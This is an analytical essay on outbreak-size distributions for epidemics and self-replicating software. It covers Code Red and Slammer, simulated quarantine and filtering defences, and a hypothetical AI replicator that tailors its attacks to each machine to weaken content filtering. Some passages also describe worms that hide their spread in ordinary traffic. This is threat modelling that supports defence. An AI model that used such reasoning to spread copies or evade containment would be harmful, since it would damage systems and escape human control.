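Miller (2018) ran 500,000 simulations for each of several cases in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*. The number of infections each host caused followed a Poisson distribution in some cases and was either three or zero in others. With R0 at 2, the chance of early extinction is about 0.20 in the Poisson case and 0.37 in the other, but major outbreaks infect about 80% of the population in both. Variation in how many infections each host causes therefore affects how often major outbreaks happen but not what share of the population they infect, as long as all hosts are equally easy to infect.

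Forecasts that give only an average hide this pattern. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) approximates the expected number of infections as the chance of a major outbreak times its size. For Britton's simulation, this is about 19% of the population, though hardly any single outbreak would infect close to that share.

The upper peak is close to total only if R0 is about 3 or more. In that case, the two peaks support the claim that a replicator infects either nearly every host or almost none, however fast it spreads. At an R0 of 1.5, a typical major outbreak leaves 42% of the susceptible hosts uninfected. The theorem shows that one replicator in one pool has two likely outcomes, and the larger can be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

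### Close to the threshold

The theorem assumes that R0 stays fixed while the pool becomes very large. If R0 is close to one and the pool is limited, the two peaks merge. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky showed in *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold* that when R0 is exactly one, the probability that an outbreak infects n hosts in total is proportional to n^(−3/2), except for very small outbreaks and the very largest.

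The exponent comes from how the number of active copies changes. At the threshold, the next event is equally likely to add a copy or remove one, so the number of active copies follows a fair random walk that starts at one and stops when it reaches zero. The chance that the walk has not reached zero after n steps falls in proportion to 1/√n. The chance that it ends at about step n is the rate of that decline, which is proportional to n^(−3/2).

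The share of outbreaks that infect at least n hosts therefore falls only as 1/√n. About 5.6% infect at least 100 hosts, and about 0.56% infect at least 10,000. Outbreaks have no typical size, and there is no gap between small and large ones. In an unlimited pool of hosts, every outbreak would still die out eventually, but the average size would be infinite because rare large outbreaks contribute so much to it. *Exploring the threshold of epidemic spreading for a stochastic SIR model* (2019) found the same exponent in simulations that mixed local and long-distance contacts, for outbreaks of roughly 10 to 2,000 hosts.

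A finite pool cuts off the distribution of outbreak sizes. Each infection leaves fewer uninfected hosts and pushes R slightly below one, and Ben-Naim and Krapivsky calculate that the largest outbreaks grow only as N^(2/3), where N is the number of hosts in the pool. This is about 100 hosts in a pool of 1,000 and 10,000 (1%) in a pool of a million. The range of R0 with this behaviour also narrows as the pool grows, from roughly 0.9 to 1.1 for 1,000 hosts to roughly 0.99 to 1.01 for a million.

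For a pool as large as the internet, an R0 this close to one would be quite a coincidence unless something pushed it there. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky suggest that prevention efforts can lower R0 towards one, and that evolution can raise it towards one in a disease that just fails to spread.

Just above the threshold, a small change in R0 has a large effect on outbreak size. Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025), in *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, simulated outbreaks in a population of 10,000. The largest tenth of outbreaks infected about 61 people or more when R0 was exactly one, and about 1,700 or more when it was 1.1, although half of the outbreaks at 1.1 still infected no more than two. In populations of a few dozen, the distribution of outbreak sizes has a second peak only once R0 reaches about 1.17. Kermack and McKendrick had already suggested that this sensitivity might explain why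 large epidemics sometimes break out with little apparent cause.

### Hosts that differ

The final-size equation also assumes that all hosts are equally easy to infect. If they are not, an outbreak infects the easiest ones first and then has to spread among the more resistant hosts that remain, so R falls faster than the number of uninfected hosts and the outbreak ends sooner.

*Dependence Structure and Epidemic Outcomes in Heterogeneous SIR Models* (2026) derives equations for this case. Let L be the total exposure during the outbreak. A host with susceptibility x escapes infection with probability e^(−xL), and the final size is one minus the average of this probability over all hosts. Suppose susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, with many hosts hard to infect and a few very easy. The average chance of escape is then 1/(1 + L). If all hosts are equally infectious once infected,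 the equations give 1 + L = R0, so the final size is 1 − 1/R0.

The effect is larger if the hosts that are easiest to infect also infect the most others. This is likely when hosts differ in how many contacts they have, since each contact is a chance both to catch the infection and to pass it on. Solving the equations for an exponential distribution gives these final sizes:

| R0 | All hosts alike | Susceptibility differs | Susceptibility and infectiousness differ together |
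|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% | 24% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% | 54% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 69% |

The two peaks remain, but the upper one moves much lower. Even with an R0 of 5, the outbreak could miss nearly a third of the hosts.

How much this applies to software depends on the replicator. The hosts susceptible to a worm that exploits a single flaw are fairly similar, except in things like how often they are online. An AI replicator that chose its attacks to suit each machine would probably find some machines much easier to infect than others, so its first successes would be a poor guide to how many it could eventually infect. If its copies were never removed, though, differences in susceptibility would only delay the infection of the harder machines, as in the SI model.

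### Networks with hubs

In the SI and SIR models, any host can infect any other, but many replicators can spread only along existing links, such as the contacts in an email address book. In a scale-free network, most hosts have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. The share of hosts with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), with γ usually between 2 and 3.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* uses scale-free networks to explain why computer viruses survived for so long while each infected only a tiny share of the world's computers. In the reports it analysed, which covered 814 viruses from February 1996 to March 2000, virus strains had characteristic lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks. Under uniform mixing, the SIS model can keep 1% of hosts infected only if R0 is about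 1.01, and it would be strange if so many different viruses all had an R0 that close to one.

They simulated the SIS model on scale-free networks of up to 8.5 million hosts, with six links per host on average, and found no threshold. Let λ be the rate at which the infection passes along a link, divided by the rate at which hosts recover. For small λ, the infected share settles at about

2 × e^(−1/(3λ)).

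The share of hosts infected is about 7% when λ is 0.1 and 0.25% when λ is 0.05. If every host had exactly six links, the same kind of calculation would put the threshold for λ at about 0.17, and both infections would die out. In a scale-free network, hubs keep the infections going because they catch them easily and pass them to many neighbours, one of which may later reinfect the hub. The threshold is the average number of links divided by the average of the squared number of links. As a scale-free network grows, its hubs make the average square grow without limit, so the threshold approaches zero.

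Hubs therefore make it easier for a replicator to persist but do not make it likely to infect every host. A virus can survive for a long time on a fraction of a percent of all hosts, an outcome that is neither total nor negligible. The 0.25% is the share infected at any one time, however. Because hosts can catch the virus repeatedly, the share infected at some point may be much higher.

The result has other limits. *Epidemic dynamics on complex networks* credits May and Lloyd with showing that any finite scale-free network has a threshold above zero, and *Quarantines as a Targeted Immunization Strategy* (2020) adds that the threshold is lower in larger networks. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, epidemics behave as they do in a homogeneous network if γ, the exponent of the link distribution, is above 4, because very large hubs are then too rare. The theory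 also doesn't fit a worm that guesses addresses at random, since such a worm can contact machines without following links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani wrote that nobody had observed a virus growing exponentially in the wild, but their data ended the year before Code Red.

When hosts gain lasting protection, the distribution of outbreak sizes can still have two peaks on a network. *The advantage of self-protecting interventions in mitigating epidemic circulation* (2022) describes this pattern on finite networks. All outbreaks are small below the threshold, but above it there is also a second group of outbreaks whose typical size is proportional to the size of the network.

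### The record of past epidemics

Records of measles outbreaks on small, isolated islands lack the gap between small and large sizes that the simple model predicts. The infection repeatedly dies out there and returns from outside, and the sizes and durations of the outbreaks follow power laws. A model that places people on a grid reproduces the exponents, which suggests that uniform mixing is the assumption that fails. Births also slowly replace immune people between outbreaks, so R0 may be only slightly above one when the next case arrives, and middling outbreaks are common at that level.

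Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a record of 395 epidemics worldwide between 1600 and 1945 for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, leaving out those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population, and had enough data to calculate it for 182 epidemics. Intensities ranged over almost four orders of magnitude without a gap. Among severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71, so epidemics that exceed a threshold ten times as high are only about five times rarer.

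This is weaker evidence against the two peaks than it may seem. Intensity depends on how deadly a disease is and how long the epidemic lasts, as well as how many people it infects. A disease that infected nearly everyone in one region could still have a moderate intensity worldwide. The record also combines diseases with different values of R0 in populations of different sizes. Even if each disease had two widely separated outcomes, the upper peaks would fall in different places, and together they could fill the gap between the two outcomes. Marani and colleagues state that nobody has yet established whether SIR models can explain their distribution.

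The historical record is more relevant to forecasts about an unseen replicator. Its R0 and its pool of susceptible hosts are unknown, so a forecast has to average over many possible upper peaks in the distribution of outbreak sizes, as the historical record does. Middling outcomes should then get a substantial probability, even if the simple model is right about each replicator. Someone who expects either total or negligible harm, with little chance of anything in between, needs a reason to think that R0 will be high and the hosts fairly similar.

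According to *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread* (2016), the usual derivation of a final-size equation works only if a host's chance of infecting another does not depend on when the first host caught the infection. When people react partway through an outbreak, their countermeasures break this condition, because hosts infected later are less likely to pass the infection on.

Rapallo and colleagues tested the effect in a detailed simulation of COVID-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont, with 4,350 simulated people and 5,000 runs. Without countermeasures, outbreaks fell into two clear groups by size, and the large ones most often infected about 56% of the population. The researchers then added the restrictions of early 2020, starting with school closures on day 17 and reaching a full lockdown on day 38. With these restrictions, outbreaks ended at every size up to about 41% of the population,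 and the two groups were much harder to tell apart. Because the restrictions began on fixed dates, some outbreaks were still at an early stage when they took effect, while others had already spread widely. If a replicator doubled in minutes, people would have far less time to interrupt an outbreak partway.

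## The race between doubling and response

How long people have to interrupt an outbreak depends on the doubling time, T, and on how far the replicator has spread when they notice it. If it has infected D hosts by then, in a pool of K susceptible hosts, it can still multiply by a factor of K/D. At a constant doubling time, this takes

W = T × log₂(K/D).

Premise 3 holds if people need longer than about W to stop the outbreak after they notice it. If D was a small share of K, a replicator on the logistic curve has about half the pool by then and reaches 99% another 6.6 doubling times later.

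The formula gives these windows for a pool of a million hosts:

| Doubling time | Noticed at 1 host | Noticed at 1,000 hosts | Noticed at 100,000 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 2.8 minutes | 85 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 37 minutes | 12 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 days | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |

The two shorter doubling times are roughly those of the Slammer and Code Red worms early in their spread.

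Noticing an outbreak at one host instead of a thousand gives people only ten more doubling times to respond. That is a month if the doubling time is three days, but 85 seconds if it is 8.5 seconds, as it is for the fastest replicator in the table. Even if that replicator could infect all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and someone noticed the very first copy, people would have about four and a half minutes to respond. Better detection alone can't make a human response fast enough against it.

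At intermediate speeds, early detection matters a great deal. If defenders need time A to act after they notice the threat, they have to notice it while the number of infected hosts, D, is below K × 2^(−A/T), where K is the total number of hosts and T is the doubling time. With a 37-minute doubling time and a six-hour delay, they have to notice before about one host in 850 is infected. A twelve-hour delay squares that factor, which lowers the threshold to about one host in 720,000.

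A slow replicator can also outpace the response. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) report in *Internet Quarantine* that most owners of machines vulnerable to Code Red took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and that thousands had not done so after six weeks. If a replicator doubled every three days and nobody noticed it until it had infected a tenth of the vulnerable machines, owners working at that pace would be too late. Such late detection is more likely if the replicator hides. Moore and colleagues mention proposed "surreptitious" worms that would conceal their spread in ordinary network traffic, whereas a worm that tries thousands of random addresses is easier to notice.

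### The timing argument for all-or-nothing outcomes

On a logistic curve, the ratio of infected to uninfected hosts, N/(K − N), doubles once every T throughout the outbreak, even when few uninfected hosts remain. As the infected share rises from 1% to 99%, this ratio goes from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, or about 13.3 doublings. The rise takes 113 seconds if the doubling time is 8.5 seconds, about 8 hours if it is 37 minutes, and 40 days if it is three days.

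Suppose that defenders stop all spread at a single moment, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 24 hours and has nothing to do with how the outbreak is going. If the outbreak starts from one host in a pool of a million and survives its early stage, the chances are:

| Doubling time | Stopped below 1% | Stopped between 1% and 99% | Stopped above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
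| 37 minutes | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 3 days | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the fastest case, middling outcomes almost never occur, as the argument predicts, but neither do negligible ones, because the replicator infects nearly the whole pool unless it dies out by chance at the start. When the doubling time is 37 minutes, a middling outcome is as likely as either extreme. A replicator that doubles every three days hardly spreads in the first day, so people can still stop it after a delay of up to a day.

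The figure of 0.1% depends on the assumption that the response is equally likely to come at any minute of the day, which gives it less than a 1% chance of coming in the first ten minutes. Defenders with both automatic and manual systems may not know whether their response will take minutes or hours. One way to represent this is to make a delay of one to ten minutes as likely as a delay of ten to a hundred, and so on up to 24 hours. The chance of a middling outcome is then about 10%, both at 8.5 seconds per doubling and at 37 minutes. Speed makes no difference here because, in a pool of a million, the replicator takes 13.3 doubling times to reach 1% and twice as long to reach 99%, so the longest delay that gives a middling outcome is always twice the shortest.

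Real defenders also react to what they see. If they always stop the spread six hours after 1,000 of a million hosts are infected, a replicator that doubles every 37 minutes will reach about 46% of the pool each time. Timing therefore produces all-or-nothing outcomes only if response times vary by much more than 13 doubling times and sometimes fall on each side of the window.

### Responses that slow the spread

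Few countermeasures stop all copying at once. If a defence blocks a share c of copying attempts and nobody removes existing copies, the growth rate falls by the same share and the doubling time rises from T to T/(1 − c). Blocking 90% of attempts would lengthen a doubling time of 8.5 seconds to 85 seconds, and the rise from 1% to 99% of susceptible hosts would take 19 minutes instead of 113 seconds. The replicator would still reach every susceptible host eventually, but defenders would have ten times as long to do something more effective.

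A staged response can stop an outbreak at an intermediate size even if no stage is luckily timed. For example, a replicator doubles every 37 minutes in a pool of a million hosts. Defenders block half its attempts to spread from the eighth hour, 90% from the twelfth and all of them from the twenty-fourth. The outbreak ends with about 23% of hosts infected. That share falls to about 4% if the first two stages come two hours earlier, and rises to about 69% if they come two hours later. If defenders had done nothing until the twenty-fourth hour, the replicator would have infected virtually every host.

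When defenders also remove copies, they can end an outbreak by bringing R below one, but the remaining copies cause more infections in the meantime. Suppose the response begins when 1% of hosts are infected, all of them still infectious. The total number of infections then depends on the strength of the response. If it holds R, as measured in an uninfected pool, at 0.5, about 2% of the pool will have been infected by the end. The total rises to about 7% if R is held at 0.9, and to about 59% if R is held at 1.5.

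### Simulated defences against Code Red

Moore and colleagues set out to find how fast a defence would have to be to contain an internet worm, whatever technology the defence used. They described defences by three parameters. The reaction time is the time needed to detect the worm, inform every participant and switch on the countermeasure. The containment strategy is the method of blocking the worm. The deployment scenario is the set of networks that take part.

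They compared two strategies. In address blacklisting, participants refuse all traffic from machines known to carry the worm, so every newly infected machine must be added to the list. In content filtering, they refuse any traffic that contains a data pattern typical of the worm, so one pattern can block every copy. Both can cut off innocent users if the detector makes a mistake.

The simulated worm resembled Code Red. It had the same 360,000 vulnerable machines to find, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. Moore and colleagues ran at least 100 simulations for each setting and judged each defence by the share of machines infected after 24 hours. They considered 24 hours about the least time that motivated specialists would need to develop and distribute a treatment, and evidence from Code Red suggested that administrators could not routinely intervene sooner.

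The researchers used the 95th percentile of the runs instead of the average, because a defence designed for the average run would often fail. A worm that finds a few vulnerable machines early by luck infects many more in the same time. With no defence, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines after four hours on average, but 80% at the 95th percentile.

If every machine takes part, blacklisting holds the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines when the reaction time is under 20 minutes, and content filtering does so when it is under two hours. The 20-minute limit matches the cap of 11,930 attempts per infected machine that Sellke and colleagues calculated for Code Red, because a machine making ten attempts a second reaches that cap in about 20 minutes. If the blacklist cuts the machine off sooner, R is below one. Content filtering doesn't depend on this cap, because it lets the worm spread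 freely until the reaction time has passed and then stops every copy.

Moore and colleagues add that with any longer reaction time, the worm would eventually infect every vulnerable machine despite blacklisting. This is too pessimistic, because a blacklist that is somewhat too slow would still leave many machines uninfected. In their model, each infected machine spreads the worm for a fixed time and then loses contact with all the others, so the final-size equation gives the share of vulnerable machines eventually infected. A reaction time of 25 minutes gives an R0 of about 1.26 and a final share of 38%. That share rises to 59% at 30 minutes, 80% at 40 minutes, and 94% at an hour.

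Faster worms leave much less time to react. If infected machines try 100 addresses a second, holding the worm to 10% requires a response within 3 minutes with blacklisting or 18 minutes with filtering. At 1,000 addresses a second, filtering has to start within 2 minutes. With these numbers of machines and addresses, a worm this fast doubles about every 8 seconds, close to the fastest case in the tables above. Two minutes is too short for a person to analyse a new worm and persuade other networks to act, but an automatic system might manage it.

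Filtering loses its advantage over blacklisting if the worm changes its content. If each infected machine sends something different, every copy needs its own pattern, and filtering works no better than blacklisting. In the Code Red simulation, the limit on response time would then fall from two hours to 20 minutes. An AI worm that composes a separate attack for each device might weaken filtering in this way, although defenders could still look for features that the attacks share.

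### Partial deployment

Universal participation is unrealistic, so Moore and colleagues also simulated the internet's actual structure on the day Code Red spread. They placed 338,652 vulnerable machines in 6,378 of the separately run networks that make up the internet and tested filtering with a two-hour reaction time.

When three-quarters of these networks filtered traffic for their own customers, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the largest internet service providers worked much better, because traffic between other networks passes through them. The top 20 could limit the worm to a minority of machines, and the top 40 could limit it to less than 5%.

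Against faster worms, gaps in coverage matter more than reaction time. Even with the 100 best-connected providers filtering, a worm that tried 100 addresses a second infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters started. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the 0.3% of paths between networks that the filters did not cover. Between individual vulnerable machines, the uncovered share was 1.1%. When half of the customer networks filtered instead, more than 5,000 in total, they could not limit even the original Code Red to 10% of vulnerable machines.

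These results support premise 3 for fast worms against the defences of 2003. Moore and colleagues concluded that a defence would have to act automatically within minutes and cover nearly all paths, and that building one would be "a daunting task". The difficulties were automation and cooperation between companies, and engineers and governments can change both. The simulations do not show that a fast worm would beat a defence in which the major providers had agreed beforehand to filter automatically.

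### Automatic defences and false alarms

The defence against a replicator can be software too, although the argument usually compares the replicator with people. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues write in *Vigilante* that containment "must be automatic because worms can spread too fast for humans to respond". In their system, ordinary computers run software that watches for attacks and broadcasts an alert when it detects one. Other computers can verify the alert without trusting the sender. Without this check, an attacker might use forged alerts to shut down healthy services.

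Limiting the speed of connections is less drastic. Moore and colleagues describe a throttle that restricts how often each computer can contact machines it has not contacted before. Ordinary programs contact new machines far less often than a scanning worm does, so most users would barely notice. If every computer had this throttle, a worm might spread up to ten times more slowly, but it would still grow exponentially. By contrast, Sellke and colleagues proposed a cap on total attempts, which can bring R below one.

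Automatic systems can't filter a new worm by its pattern because nobody has identified one yet. They have to look for suspicious behaviour, which healthy machines sometimes show too. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, proposed blocking a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it after a short time, even if no one has inspected it. They call the principle "assume guilty before proven innocent" and compare it to the quarantines of the SARS epidemic.

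If the detector catches an unblocked infected machine after a time 1/λ on average, and each quarantine lasts a time Q, then the share of infected machines in quarantine at any moment is about

λQ / (1 + λQ).

The same formula gives the share of healthy machines in quarantine, with λ as the rate of false alarms. Suppose the detector takes five minutes to catch an infected machine, mistakenly flags each healthy one once every ten hours, and blocks each flagged machine for ten minutes. Two-thirds of infected machines are then in quarantine, but only 1.6% of healthy ones. The worm's growth rate falls to about a third, so a 37-minute doubling time becomes nearly two hours. If owners are also cleaning their machines at a steady rate, R also falls to about a third, and a worm with an R0 of 2 dies out.

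The false alarms are tolerable because the quarantine is short. In a network of 10,000 healthy machines, this detector would raise almost a thousand false alarms an hour, far more than any security team could check. If each flagged machine stayed blocked for ten hours until someone inspected it, half of the healthy machines would be offline at any time. The method works best against moderately fast worms. A worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds would double about 35 times in the five minutes this detector takes to catch an infected machine, so stopping it would require a detector that reacts in seconds.

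### Alerts and patches that spread

An alert can also spread exponentially if each machine that receives it passes it on. *Worm Versus Alert* models this as a contest on a network in which a small share of machines are detectors. A worm infects any ordinary machine it reaches, but sets off an alert if it reaches a detector. Infected machines keep sending out worms while alerted machines keep sending out alerts.

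The outcome depends heavily on how fast alerts spread relative to the worm. Suppose a pool has a million machines, one in a thousand is a detector, and an alert makes any uninfected machine immune at once. By the time the worm hits its first detector, it has typically infected several hundred machines. If alerts grow at the same rate as the worm, they never catch up, and the worm infects about 99% of the pool. If alerts grow at twice the rate, the number of alerted machines rises with the square of the number infected, and the worm infects about 3% of the pool. At three times the rate, it infects about 0.1%.

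Defenders have one natural advantage over a worm that guesses addresses. The worm wastes nearly all of its attempts, whereas a defence with a list of its members can send every alert to a machine that needs it. The advantage largely disappears if the attacker has a list too.

A delay before the first alerts, however, lets the worm spread much further. In the same example, with alerts growing at twice the worm's rate, the worm infects about 60% of the pool instead of 3% if each detector needs five of the worm's doubling times to prepare its first alert. Five doubling times is about three hours for a worm that doubles every 37 minutes, but only 42 seconds for one that doubles every 8.5 seconds.

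In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) studied a network in which each part has a dedicated server. The servers pass alerts to one another, filter out the worm and supply nearby machines with patches, which are corrections that remove the flaw. The 2008 journal version concludes that even "dumb" worms that guess addresses at random require very fast patching.

Microsoft researchers led by Vojnovic also proposed sending software updates from computer to computer, much as worms spread. Schneier called this "a stupid idea" in *Benevolent Worms*. The objection is strongest against a patch that installs itself without the owner's permission, because breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, even with good intentions. If such a patch were faulty, it would also copy itself quickly, and its makers could not easily recall it. Servers that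 owners have chosen to trust can distribute patches quickly without either problem.

### Patching before an outbreak

A patch that owners install before an outbreak requires no response time. It also slows any random-scanning worm that appears later. Fixing half of the vulnerable machines doubles the worm's doubling time and halves its R. The hard part is finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them, and AI has changed the pace of this work for both attackers and defenders.

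In October 2026, two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, caused worldwide alarm. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in identifying the problem. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that AI helped researchers build working attacks and defenders test the repairs.

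Human decisions caused much of the delay. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) traces the history of one flaw to an audit in 2024. PHP's security team could not agree on a repair because the options risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses, and work stalled and restarted for months. The fixes came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attacks had started four days earlier.

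The security company CrowdSec had a filter against the attack running 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix, according to the company's own account in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). Five days of its data showed no mass exploitation, because no public attack worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. Its sensors detected about 130 new sources of attack a day over the last three days, with no upward trend. If a worm had been spreading through the flaws, that number should have grown exponentially. The episode is therefore evidence about how quickly defenders can prepare, but it doesn't test whether they could respond faster than a replicator spreads.

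Many organisations disconnected their servers. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline, and that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of no successful break-in despite millions of attempts. Disconnection works within minutes and requires no understanding of the flaw, but it causes some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Patches do not cover every server. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 or older, so servers running those versions remain vulnerable unless their owners upgrade or protect them another way.

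Hurried patches can themselves take systems down. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's outage happened because patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to restart properly, but the agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix it had been installing since the summer, and said AI was not the cause. The link to hurried patching is therefore fairly direct for the NSA but doubtful for Microsoft.

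The amount of patching makes more such failures likely. Microsoft fixed over 1,200 flaws in November, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). In the same article, security executive Yuval Itzchakov says that organisations install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing. If an organisation made 1,200 separate changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage would be about 70%.

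Most of these patches close flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. According to The Straits Times, attackers had exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, or about one in 73. Defenders can't be sure which flaws attackers will choose, so they have to weigh many small risks of an outage against a few large risks of a break-in.

Testing a patch on a few machines first reduces the risk of an outage but uses up part of the time available to respond. During a one-day trial, a replicator that doubles every three days completes a third of a doubling, while one that doubles every 37 minutes completes about 39, enough to spread from one host to all of them in a pool of any realistic size. Defenders who expect fast replicators therefore have to test before an outbreak starts or rely on measures that are easy to reverse, such as filters and short quarantines.

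## What fast computer worms reached

Some worms have spread faster than anyone could test and install a patch, so premise 3 was true of them. Their history shows how many hosts a replicator reaches when it spreads that fast (premise 2) and what besides a human response can slow or stop it (premise 4).

### Predictions of extreme speed

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) simulated the 15-minute worm that Weaver had predicted, using an internet with 300,000 vulnerable machines. A worm that tried 100 addresses a second infected practically all of the machines in less than an hour. A version that started with a list of likely victims, and whose copies avoided trying the same addresses, took about 15 minutes. They named it the Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's line about everyone being famous for 15 minutes. They also estimated that a "flash worm",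 which would start with a list of nearly every vulnerable machine, could infect about three million web servers in under 30 seconds.

Two years later, Staniford, Moore and colleagues wrote in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004) that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time a flash worm would need. In their simulation, which used measured internet delays, a worm infected 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds and 99% in 1.2 seconds. It could not have spread much faster, because a message took about a tenth of a second on average to cross the internet. The last few machines, in poorly connected places, took several seconds. A defence that compares reports from several sites could not react in that time unless networks held back some of their traffic.

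Like the logistic curve, both simulations assume that the worm can reach every machine in its pool, so they show only how long that would take. The pools were also small compared with the internet, which had about 147 million hosts in January 2002. The Warhol worm's 300,000 victims would have been 0.2% of those hosts. The worm with the widest reach in the 2002 paper is a slow, stealthy one that could arguably infect 10 million machines through file-sharing programs.

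A flash worm misses some vulnerable machines because its target list is out of date as soon as the attacker finishes it. If a machine near the start of the chain turns out not to be vulnerable, all the machines it was meant to infect may also go uninfected. By 2004, nobody had reported a flash worm outside a simulation.

### Slammer

The closest real case is Slammer, also called Sapphire, which began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server, a database program, and in a smaller version bundled with other software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic that reached unused parts of the internet, where almost any message indicates scanning.

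In the first minute, the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. After about three minutes, the worm was scanning more than 55 million addresses a second. Within ten minutes it had infected over 90% of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, and the true number was certainly higher, because their monitors could not detect every copy.

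Slammer's own traffic slowed its spread. The whole worm fitted into a single message of 404 bytes, which an infected machine sent out as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, each machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average. At that rate, 75,000 machines would have tried 300 million a second, over five times the peak that Moore and colleagues measured. The measured peak was lower because the copies were competing for the same connections and some networks had shut down under the load. On the logistic curve, a worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds takes less than three minutes to go from one machine to 90% of a pool of 75,000. Congestion therefore delayed Slammer by several minutes at most, slowing the replicator without stopping it, as waste heat does in Freitas's calculation.

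People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many sites were blocking Slammer's messages within an hour. Conditions for blocking were ideal, because the messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that carried little other important traffic. If Slammer had attacked web servers through their usual channel, blocking it could have done more damage than the worm. The filters relieved the congestion, but premise 3 held, because the first filters started long after Slammer had infected almost every susceptible host, too late to limit the number of infections.

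For Slammer, premise 2 was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. According to InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web*, the main survey of internet hosts found 317.6 million in January 2005, after growth of 36.3% that year and 35.8% the year before. That implies about 172 million in January 2003. Slammer infected 75,000 machines, or 0.04% of these hosts (about one in 2,300). The percentage is approximate because the survey counts addresses with an assigned name and misses many machines inside private networks. Even if Slammer infected twice as many machines as the monitors detected, it left more than 99.9% of the internet's hosts uninfected.

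### Code Red

Code Red spread far more slowly than Slammer but infected more machines. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 addresses infected in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001, nearly five times Slammer's total. The usual figure for Code Red's doubling time is 37 minutes, about 260 times as long as Slammer's.

Both doubling times may be somewhat too long. The Slammer team's 8.5 seconds is the average time an infected machine took to infect another, based on an estimate of seven new infections per machine per minute. If new copies start spreading immediately, a population growing at that rate doubles in about six seconds. For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of 1.8 new infections per machine per hour, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, still more than 200 times as long as Slammer's.

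Code Red reached more machines because more were vulnerable. It attacked Microsoft's web server software, IIS, which ran on about 10 million machines according to *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Code Red infected about 360,000 of them, or under 4%. These may have been nearly all the vulnerable machines it could reach from the public internet, because many owners had installed the patch or had their servers behind firewalls. The paper estimates that Code Red could have infected nearly all the machines available to it in under 15 minutes, instead of about 12 hours, if it had scanned as efficiently as Slammer. The total would have been about the same.

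An earlier version of Code Red had appeared a week before and hardly spread. A programming fault made every copy try the same addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly contacted machines that were already infected or could not be infected. The second version corrected this fault and was otherwise almost identical. Slammer had a similar fault, which restricted each copy to part of the internet's addresses, but its copies started from different points and together still covered nearly all of them. A fault in the replicator can therefore make premise 4 fail, depending on whether it affects all copies in the same way.

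Code Red's main outbreak ended at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. The cutoff made little difference to the total number of machines infected, because the number of active copies had levelled off a few hours earlier. Some infected machines had inaccurate clocks and kept spreading the worm until its programmed restart on 1 August.

By then, many owners had repaired their machines. Staniford and colleagues found that the worm's initial growth rate had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 per hour, which suggests that less than 40% of the original pool remained vulnerable. But Moore and colleagues counted 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the second outbreak, 77% of the total in the first. Part of the gap between these estimates may come from machines that changed address during the day and were counted more than once. On either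 measure, patching reduced the worm's reach in the second outbreak, but it came far too late to limit the first.

### The record from 1988 to 2026

The worms in this table differ in almost every other way, but none came close to infecting every host on the internet.

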